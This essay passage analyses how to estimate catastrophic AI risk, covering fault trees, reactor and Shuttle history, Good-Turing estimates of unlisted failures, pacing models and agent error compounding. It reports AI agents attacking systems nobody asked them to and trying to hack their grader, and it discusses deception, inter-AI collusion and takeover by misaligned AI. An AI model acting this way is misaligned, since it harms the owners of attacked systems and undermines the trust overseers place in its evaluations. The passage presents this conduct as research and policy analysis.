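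### What people don't notice is missing

Engineers often list possible failures in a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts them into branches. A fault tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "everything else". If someone removes the ignition branch, its probability should move to "everything else", because the ignition is still as likely to fail.

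*Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, tested whether people make this adjustment and found them "quite insensitive" to the missing branches. Splitting one branch into two made the problem it represented seem more important, but adding detail to the tree generally had only small effects. This suggests that unpacking doesn't always affect people as much as it did the doctors and auditors, and that omissions may be the more serious problem.

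A person who reads a list of thirty AI dangers may therefore give too much weight to each of them and too little to everything else. The first error raises their estimate of the total risk and the second lowers it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because the first depends on how the writer divided up the known dangers and the second on how much danger nobody has thought of.

### Reactors and rockets

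Some of engineers' estimates of the risk of rare disasters are old enough to compare with what happened. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects several cases. One is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full modern analysis of the risk from nuclear power stations. It put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

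By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate at that point was ten times the prediction.

Chance might explain some of this gap. If the prediction were right, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, with about a 4 percent chance of three or more. The comparison also isn't quite fair, since the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. But Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there, and counting each reactor would widen the gap.

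The causes of the accidents are more revealing than their number. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments didn't show the operators clearly what was happening, a problem the study's calculation had left out. Chernobyl's operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses at the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk. Counting only Fukushima, the rate is one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. The study therefore seems to have underestimated the total risk because it missed some dangers, since it was roughly right about the ones it listed.

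*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used what NASA had learned over 30 years to recalculate the Space Shuttle's risk at different points in its history. It put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to the figures that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. Earlier estimates of the risk per flight ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which killed the crew of Challenger. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been about 12 percent, so the long run of successes was mostly luck. By the end of the programme, the risk had fallen almost tenfold, which would put it at roughly 1 in 100.

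The Shuttle's safety improved unevenly. Redesigns after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40 percent. To comply with a government directive, NASA then stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the Shuttle's fuel tank. More pieces of foam broke off and hit the Shuttle, which raised the risk by about 80 percent. In 2003, damage from a piece of foam destroyed Columbia. A list of dangers can therefore go out of date even after engineers have improved the system, because a change made for other reasons may make an old danger much worse.

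Benjamin and colleagues compared the total risk with the risk from known and properly understood dangers. For the older rockets, they worked this out from how failure rates fell over time.

| System | Total risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Space Shuttle, before the 25th flight | About 5 times |
| Space Shuttle, before the 87th flight | About 3 times |
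| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, at first | About 10 times |
| Atlas rocket, at first | About 3 times |
| Delta rocket, at first | About the same |

The Delta rocket did well because engineers had based it on an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Most of the unexpected failures had already happened on Thor, and the engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. The Soviet Union built the Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure, and they did much worse.

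Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to suggest how much engineers should add to their risk estimates for dangers they don't know about or don't fully understand. For a new system built without much time pressure or new technology, they suggest adding about as much as the known risk. For a system that uses new technology and is built under significant time pressure, by people who treat cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, they suggest adding about four times the known risk, and in extreme cases up to nine times.

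Advanced AI is new and companies are developing it in a hurry, so it seems to belong near the top of this range. If known failure modes gave humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, adding four times as much cumulative hazard would lower that to about 60 percent, and adding nine times as much would lower it to about 35 percent.

However, most of the data come from spaceflight, and the known risks in these studies came from detailed models of machines. Lists of AI dangers include many scenarios that a reactor study would have left out because nobody has seen anything like them. The estimate of the known risk may therefore be too high, and multiplying it by five or ten would also multiply the exaggeration.

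### Estimating what nobody has seen

An *unlisted failure mode* is one that nobody has identified. In 1953, the mathematician I. J. Good published a method for estimating how much is missing from a list without knowing what is missing, and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't caught before.

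The *Good-Turing estimate* is very simple. Sort the observations into types, count the types that have appeared exactly once, and divide by the total number of observations:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ N

Suppose investigators have records of 40 AI incidents. Twenty-eight belong to types that have occurred at least twice, and each of the other 12 is the only one of its type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 12 ÷ 40, or 30 percent.

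To see why this works, suppose the next incident has happened, bringing the total to 41. It is of a new type only if it is a one-off, meaning that none of the other 40 is of the same type. If all 41 came from the same source and their order doesn't matter, the last is as likely to be a one-off as any other. The chance that it is of a new type is therefore the expected share of one-offs among 41 incidents, which should be close to the share among the 40 already on record.

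If almost every incident is a one-off, most of the danger probably comes from types that nobody has recorded, whereas the list is probably close to complete, at least for common incidents, when nearly all of them repeat earlier ones. The share of one-offs gives an estimate of the combined probability of all the missing types, but not their number. A 30 percent chance that the next incident is of a new type could come from a few moderately common types or from thousands of very rare ones.

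A sample of 40 is small, and the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The method is almost useless for the three reactor accidents, because they had three different causes and it therefore gives a 100 percent chance that the next accident will have a new cause too. That result does at least point in the right direction, since surprises had played a large part in the record up to then.

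Suitable data exist for ordinary AI incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), one of the frameworks added to the database in December 2025 classified 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI. Someone could count the one-offs in a collection like this, but the result would depend heavily on how finely the researchers had sorted the incidents. There will be few one-offs if "an AI system gave false information" is a single type, but nearly every incident will be one if that type is split by subject and kind of user.

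The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future incidents will come from the same distribution as past ones. But AI changes quickly, and more capable systems may fail in ways that weaker systems could not. If they do, the chance of a new kind of failure is higher than the estimate.

A deeper problem is that the data can't include any failure mode that destroys humanity. Recorded incidents might still be informative if catastrophes begin the same way as smaller accidents, as they often do in engineering. But if the worst failures come from an AI that behaves well until no one can stop it, we can learn little about them from the share of one-offs among today's incidents.

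### How complete the lists of AI risks are

The repository began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 published frameworks, and by December 2025 it had more than 1,700 from 74. The number of new entries per framework has not fallen. It was about 18 in the first version and roughly 22 in the December update, which added about 200 entries from nine frameworks.

The database records the risks that each framework describes, so the same danger can appear many times under different names, and new entries don't necessarily mean that researchers have found new dangers. Different dangers can also share a name. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking personal information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Some entries turned out not to be risks. For example, one framework listed "Governance - Regulation" without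 explaining the danger.

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries into 24 broader categories, which better show how much each framework leaves out. On average, a framework covered only eight of the 24, and even the most complete one covered 20. Only 7 percent of the frameworks discussed dangers from several AI systems interacting, although collusion between AIs could defeat several safeguards at once. Most lists therefore omit many dangers that other researchers have already described. Combining the lists fixes this, but it can't reveal a danger that none of them includes.

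The combined list also cannot provide a survival probability, because many of its entries, such as plagiarism and toxic content, could not plausibly cause a global catastrophe. The result would also depend on whether one counted entries or categories. Treating each of the 1,725 entries as an independent failure mode with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring would give humanity an 18 percent chance of survival, while treating each of the 24 categories that way would give it a 98 percent chance.

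The categories of possible failure modes overlap, so a single catastrophe might belong to two of them. One category covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, another covers AI systems with dangerous abilities, and a third covers people who use AI to build weapons or launch cyberattacks.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on how to audit AI systems, calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", and describes this as a result of covering so much, not a flaw. For the minefield argument, the repository is good evidence that people can name a very large number of dangers, but almost no evidence about the total risk.

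Toby Ord accounted for missing dangers by giving them their own estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of several risks would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord put unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 and "unforeseen" human-caused risks at about 1 in 30. A mixed group of "other" human-caused risks, including nanotechnology and lasting dystopias, got 1 in 50. Ord put nuclear war and climate change at only about 1 in 1,000 each, making unforeseen dangers about 33 times as likely as either one to destroy humanity's potential.

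This allowance is small by engineering standards. Ord put the total risk at about 1 in 6, which makes the unforeseen part roughly a quarter as large as everything else combined. Benjamin and colleagues would add an allowance at least as large as the known risk for almost any new system. One reason for the difference is that Ord's categories are much broader than the scenarios in a reactor study. "Unaligned AI" can include ways of losing control that nobody has described, so the unforeseen category has less to cover. A list of thirty specific failure modes would need a larger allowance.

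It is also unclear which risks Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes. The Forum post points out that Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes power but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control, without saying whether the estimate covers them. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. The post calls even this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject.

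Allowing for unlisted failure modes lowers the chance of survival in the running example. If the 30 known failure modes account for only 70 percent of the cumulative hazard, H rises from 1.54 to 2.2, and the chance of survival falls from 21 to 11 percent. Even if humanity avoided all 30, the unlisted ones would leave it with only about a 52 percent chance of survival.

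## Whether moving more slowly lowers the total risk

Slowing down gives people more time to look for failure modes that are still unlisted, just as someone walking across a minefield has more time to spot mines than someone running. But slowing down doesn't remove those dangers, and it prolongs exposure to any others that persist during the transition. If the minefield were also being shelled, a slow walker would spend longer under fire. Whether slowing down lowers the total risk depends on which danger is greater and on how the extra time is used.

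### Danger per month and danger per step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* is the danger of being in a certain situation, so it builds up over time, while *step hazard* is the danger of moving from one situation to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroid impacts as its example of a state hazard. Unless people learn to deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029.

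With AI, state hazard comes from the models already in use, because each month of use adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

The worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a 75 percent risk over 18 months (H = 1.386). Suppose developers make the same progress at half or twice the speed, and nobody learns anything about safety in that time. Doubling the duration doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged.

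| Duration | All state hazard | Half of each | All step hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 18 months | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 36 months | 94% | 88% | 75% |

Slowing down never lowers the risk in this table. It would help only if people used the time to gain protection, or if the hazard rate fell for another reason, such as governments getting better at handling emergencies. The minefield argument is therefore not by itself a reason to go slowly. If each mine lies at a particular level of capability, developers have to pass all of them however fast they go.

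### The case for moving faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth and risk starts from the fact that standing still isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, speed makes no difference to whether a catastrophe eventually happens unless some future level is safe enough. If there is such a level, humanity has a better chance of reaching it by getting there sooner.

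Faster growth also means that people can afford to spend heavily on safety sooner. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth gives people both higher consumption and greater safety.

Moving faster doesn't change the total step hazard if the monthly hazard rises in proportion to the pace. But haste may make each step more dangerous. If moving twice as fast tripled the monthly step hazard, the total would be one and a half times as large, because the tripled hazard would last half as long.

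The argument is also about technology as a whole. If all technology advances twice as fast, safety methods arrive twice as fast too. People who want to slow AI down usually want to delay more capable models while safety research continues, which would mean we know more about safety at each level of capability. So one can agree that permanent stagnation would be dangerous and still favour a year's delay in AI.

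### What the extra time has to buy

Gan, an economist, built a model of this kind of delay. It covers the same 18 months and has four parts:

1. *Computing power.* A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. The total doubles every six months.
2. *Capability.* Research speeds up as computing power grows and as the lab's own models get better at research. By the end it is 28 times as fast as at the start, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months.
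3. *Hazard.* More capable models are more dangerous to run and to develop. State and step hazard are equal at full speed, and together they rise from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months.
4. *Safety knowledge.* Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model.

The hazard rate is then

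(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month at the current capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Waiting has a benefit and a cost. For a short delay, after which the lab continues along the same path, the hazard saved per month is about

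m × A − w

where m is the amount of safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard that still lies ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the beginning this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The lab gains a lot by waiting because nearly all the danger is still to come and its current model is fairly safe. After about month 16 the result is negative. The current model is by then dangerous to keep running, and new knowledge has little danger left to reduce.

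In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This result is an assumption, because Gan chose the share of later hazard that each month of safety research removes, 8.3 percent, to produce it. The 40 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that good regulation could reduce the risk that far. If a month of research removed 1 percent instead, the same pause would lower the risk only to about 71 percent.

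Under the most effective policy in the paper's main comparison, the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path, with every advance exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research.

Gan calculates that this policy would leave an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Gan gets the 8 percent by assuming that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as originally estimated. If the original estimate is right, the risk is 2 percent. However, customers would get no service for 30 months, and the value of the services they received over five years would fall by 13 percent.

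All these figures depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan describes the inputs as "judgments, not estimates". The 75 percent figure is also much higher than many others. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down increase the total risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would make the period last 30 months and raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Making labs do their research with models from 21 months earlier would raise it to about 92 percent, because that rule causes the most delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

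A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk to about 70 percent, even if nobody learned anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then passes more quickly through the levels where state hazard is highest. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a sudden burst of progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. Many people fear that it would, and they call the unused computing power an *overhang*.

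A government may also be unable to limit both hazard and delay as much as it wants if safety research is too unproductive. Suppose it wants to hold the combined hazard below about 0.05 a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. Without protection, running the final model would produce 57 times that much hazard, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

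### A limit on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project offers four ways for the United States to slow its leading companies, and suggests starting with the simplest:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months;
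- the monthly limit on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent, with outside assessors estimating it.

The group considers the last option, a limit on risk, the best if governments can carry it out well. A company could meet the limit with a safer design or better monitoring, without necessarily slowing down. The limit would slow companies mainly when they were about to do something dangerous, whereas fixed shares of computing power cause most of their delay early on, when the danger is still low.

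The risk allowed by a limit of one percent a month adds up, even though the limit sounds strict. The totals below assume that every company stays exactly at the limit and that the companies' hazards are independent.

| Companies | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 78% |

With five companies and 30 months, H is 5 × 30 × 0.01 = 1.5, almost the same as in the running example of 30 mines. If the five companies shared a single flaw and so always failed together, the risk would be only 26 percent.

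The AI Futures Project calls the 1 percent limit "enormously high", and its own example, with three companies, has a total risk of about 40 percent. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group doubts that companies could easily achieve even 1 percent during very rapid progress.

The table also shows that under any fixed monthly limit, a company that stays at the limit creates more total risk the longer it takes. A government that slowed development without tightening the limit could therefore allow a larger total. In practice, companies might stay well below the limit. In Gan's model, the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk satisfies a monthly limit that would by itself allow a total of 77 percent over 30 months.

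Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly. To keep that risk below 10 percent, five companies could share a limit of H = 0.105. Over 30 months, each company could then run a risk of about 0.07 percent a month, one fourteenth of the proposed figure.

Any such limit depends on assessors who can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use a vague standard to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems and notes that a recent risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave no numerical estimate of the risk.

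### When to slow down

People who agree that a delay would help may still disagree about when it should happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that under many assumptions it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In Gan's model, an earlier pause usually lowers the risk more, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk from then on. A year's pause at the beginning, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting is better only if later AI models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Even then, the later pause leaves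 a 27 percent risk, only slightly lower than the 30 percent left by the earlier one.

A plan to pause late is also harder to carry out. The last half of the capability gain takes about three months in this model, so a government that needed four months to agree on a pause could miss the chance.

Bostrom's main question, however, is how much risk people alive today should accept, in their own interest, for the benefits of superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in an operation but will certainly die without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the causes.

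In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait for better safety methods, the best delay is often a few years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon becomes low, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

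Whether it makes sense to wait depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year while it waits. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait another year if that would raise the chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points. But if individuals die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, waiting is worth it for them only if it adds about two percentage points, 25 times as much.

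Bostrom's preference for short delays doesn't show that moving quickly makes extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work.

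The incident did little damage. But Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take control of computers across the whole internet.

The essay's argument for delay depends on how useful the extra time would be. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act effectively in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show the relevant faults, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and used it for alignment.

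In Gan's model, this is a claim that safety research has become much more productive. The claim is plausible because researchers can now observe failures they once had to imagine. But they can find more faults without being able to remove them, and Gan calls Amodei's view a reason for optimism rather than a number that a regulator could rely on. Today's models may also have different faults from the models that could cause a catastrophe. If so, some of what researchers learn now would not apply to the later models.

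Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

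### If the cautious leader is overtaken

The main objection to slowing down, which Karnofsky's racers already faced, is that it may let a less careful developer get ahead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing AI because the leaders will be able to shape the rules for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a complete halt partly for this reason. It instead proposes speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI.

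The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. A leader acting alone could therefore delay for about a year before losing its lead, which is why Gan uses a 12-month limit. If making AI safe takes five years, one country can't delay long enough by itself.

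Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent if the leader moves at full speed. If the leader slows down, the risk falls to 40 percent if it stays ahead but rises to 90 percent if a rival overtakes it. Slowing down is then safer unless the chance of being overtaken is above 70 percent. Someone who also fears living under an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would set that threshold lower.

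The AI Futures Project thinks a temporary slowdown would be worthwhile even without China's agreement. China might slow down too, since it also has reason to fear unsafe AI, and the United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, but if it collapsed, countries could use the computing power they had held back to race very fast.

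Racing also does less to protect the lead if rivals can steal the results. American AI companies can't yet keep out the best-equipped government hackers, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability research while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead at the stage when the lead matters most.

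## Failures that can be survived and learned from

Extra time is most useful if people can notice and correct their mistakes before the next danger arrives. The product rule treats every failure as final. A prominent AI researcher once used the same mathematics to argue that language models were bound to fail at long answers. Models now routinely write long, correct answers because they can recover from many of their errors.

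### LeCun's argument against language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, who then worked at New York University and Meta, presented a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate in New York. ("Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each token from the ones before it.) The argument appears again in a Harvard lecture, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

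P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

This is the minefield formula, with tokens in place of mines. The algebra is right, but in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun explicitly states the independence assumption in one version of his slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

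The first assumption exaggerates the danger. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the others almost certain to be right. If only 20 of 1,000 tokens are key and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole answer is correct about 82 percent of the time.

The third assumption matters most here. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Miranda proposes testing a model of this process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving it at each step, and one that is off track has a 10 percent chance of returning. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at

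0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.001) = 99 percent

and stays there however long the task is. Without recovery, it would fall towards zero.

But the agent has to be able to recover from every error. If one in a hundred of these errors were permanent, the agent would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100,000 steps without a permanent error. That chance would again fall exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends only on how often permanent errors occur.

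### A million steps

Suppose a task has a million steps, an AI gets each step wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. An AI working alone will make about a thousand errors, so it has practically no chance of finishing without one.

Now suppose the AI makes several independent attempts at each step and uses the majority answer. With three attempts, a step can go wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. The chance of that is

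3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 3e²

or about 3 in a million. With five attempts, at least three must be wrong, which has a chance of about 10e³, or 1 in 100 million.

| Attempts at each step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10^434 |
| Majority of three | 3 in a million | 5% |
| Majority of five | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed only five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

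Meyerson and colleagues had fresh copies of a small, cheap model vote on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Each copy saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong one wins by k votes is

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k)

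where p is the chance that a single vote is right. For p = 99.9 percent and k = 3, this is about 1 in a billion. Requiring a lead of one more vote makes it about a thousand times smaller, so a small increase in effort allows a much longer task.

The main threat was that several votes might be wrong on the same move. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move. But over the full puzzle, when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues treated such answers as a sign of confusion and discarded them, which removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

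A system like this can fail if even a few errors affect every attempt at the same step. If 1 percent of the errors in the million-step example were of this kind, about ten steps would go wrong no matter how many attempts the AI made, and the chance of a perfect result would be about 1 in 22,000. Errors in the puzzle were also unusually easy to correct, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and every move had one right answer. Real projects rarely come with a correct plan already divided into small steps.

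### How long agents can keep going

METR measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. METR's early results roughly fitted this model.

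Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they managed over 20 percent. This may be because people are better at repairing mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing the results of more and less able people would produce the same pattern.

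In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens after a mistake. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them got fewer than half of the runs entirely right after 15 steps.

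Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation record so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer errors. More errors made the model less accurate at step 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Deleting the earlier answers from the record also helped.

This effect makes recovery harder, but it can't change the chance of a perfect run, because a run with an error is already imperfect. An AI accident could likewise make it harder for the world to recover from the next danger if it left governments weaker or more hostile to each other.

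The experiments also suggest that majority voting works much better when each vote concerns one small step that the model usually gets right, as in the Towers of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues found that voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single answer.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, which gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

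S(t) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

where T is the time horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a task ten times as long as the time horizon, a constant rate gives a 0.1 percent chance of success, the AI estimate gives 6 percent and the human estimate gives 20 percent.

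An agent's failure rate may fall over time because the hard tasks tend to fail early, not because the agent recovers from its mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, each with a 10 percent chance of failure per hour, and 100 hard ones, each with a 90 percent chance. In the first hour, it fails at half of the 200 tasks. Of the 100 that remain, 90 are easy, so in the second hour it fails at only 18 percent, even though it has learned nothing and no task has become easier.

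*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that we can't use time-horizon curves like METR's to distinguish this effect from a real improvement during a task. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same kind of task at two lengths. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read.

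Whatever the cause, time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, up from about five hours for the previous model. The estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that were still hard enough.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It concludes that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling every four months. But models did worse where success depended on judgement.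 AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that errors in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in task length.

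LeCun's formula implies that a model with any noticeable error rate per token has almost no chance of completing such long tasks. The formula was wrong because developers made errors rarer and models learned to fix many of the rest. The minefield argument is wrong for the same reason if people can fix most AI failures, but not if the failures are permanent.

### The first critical try

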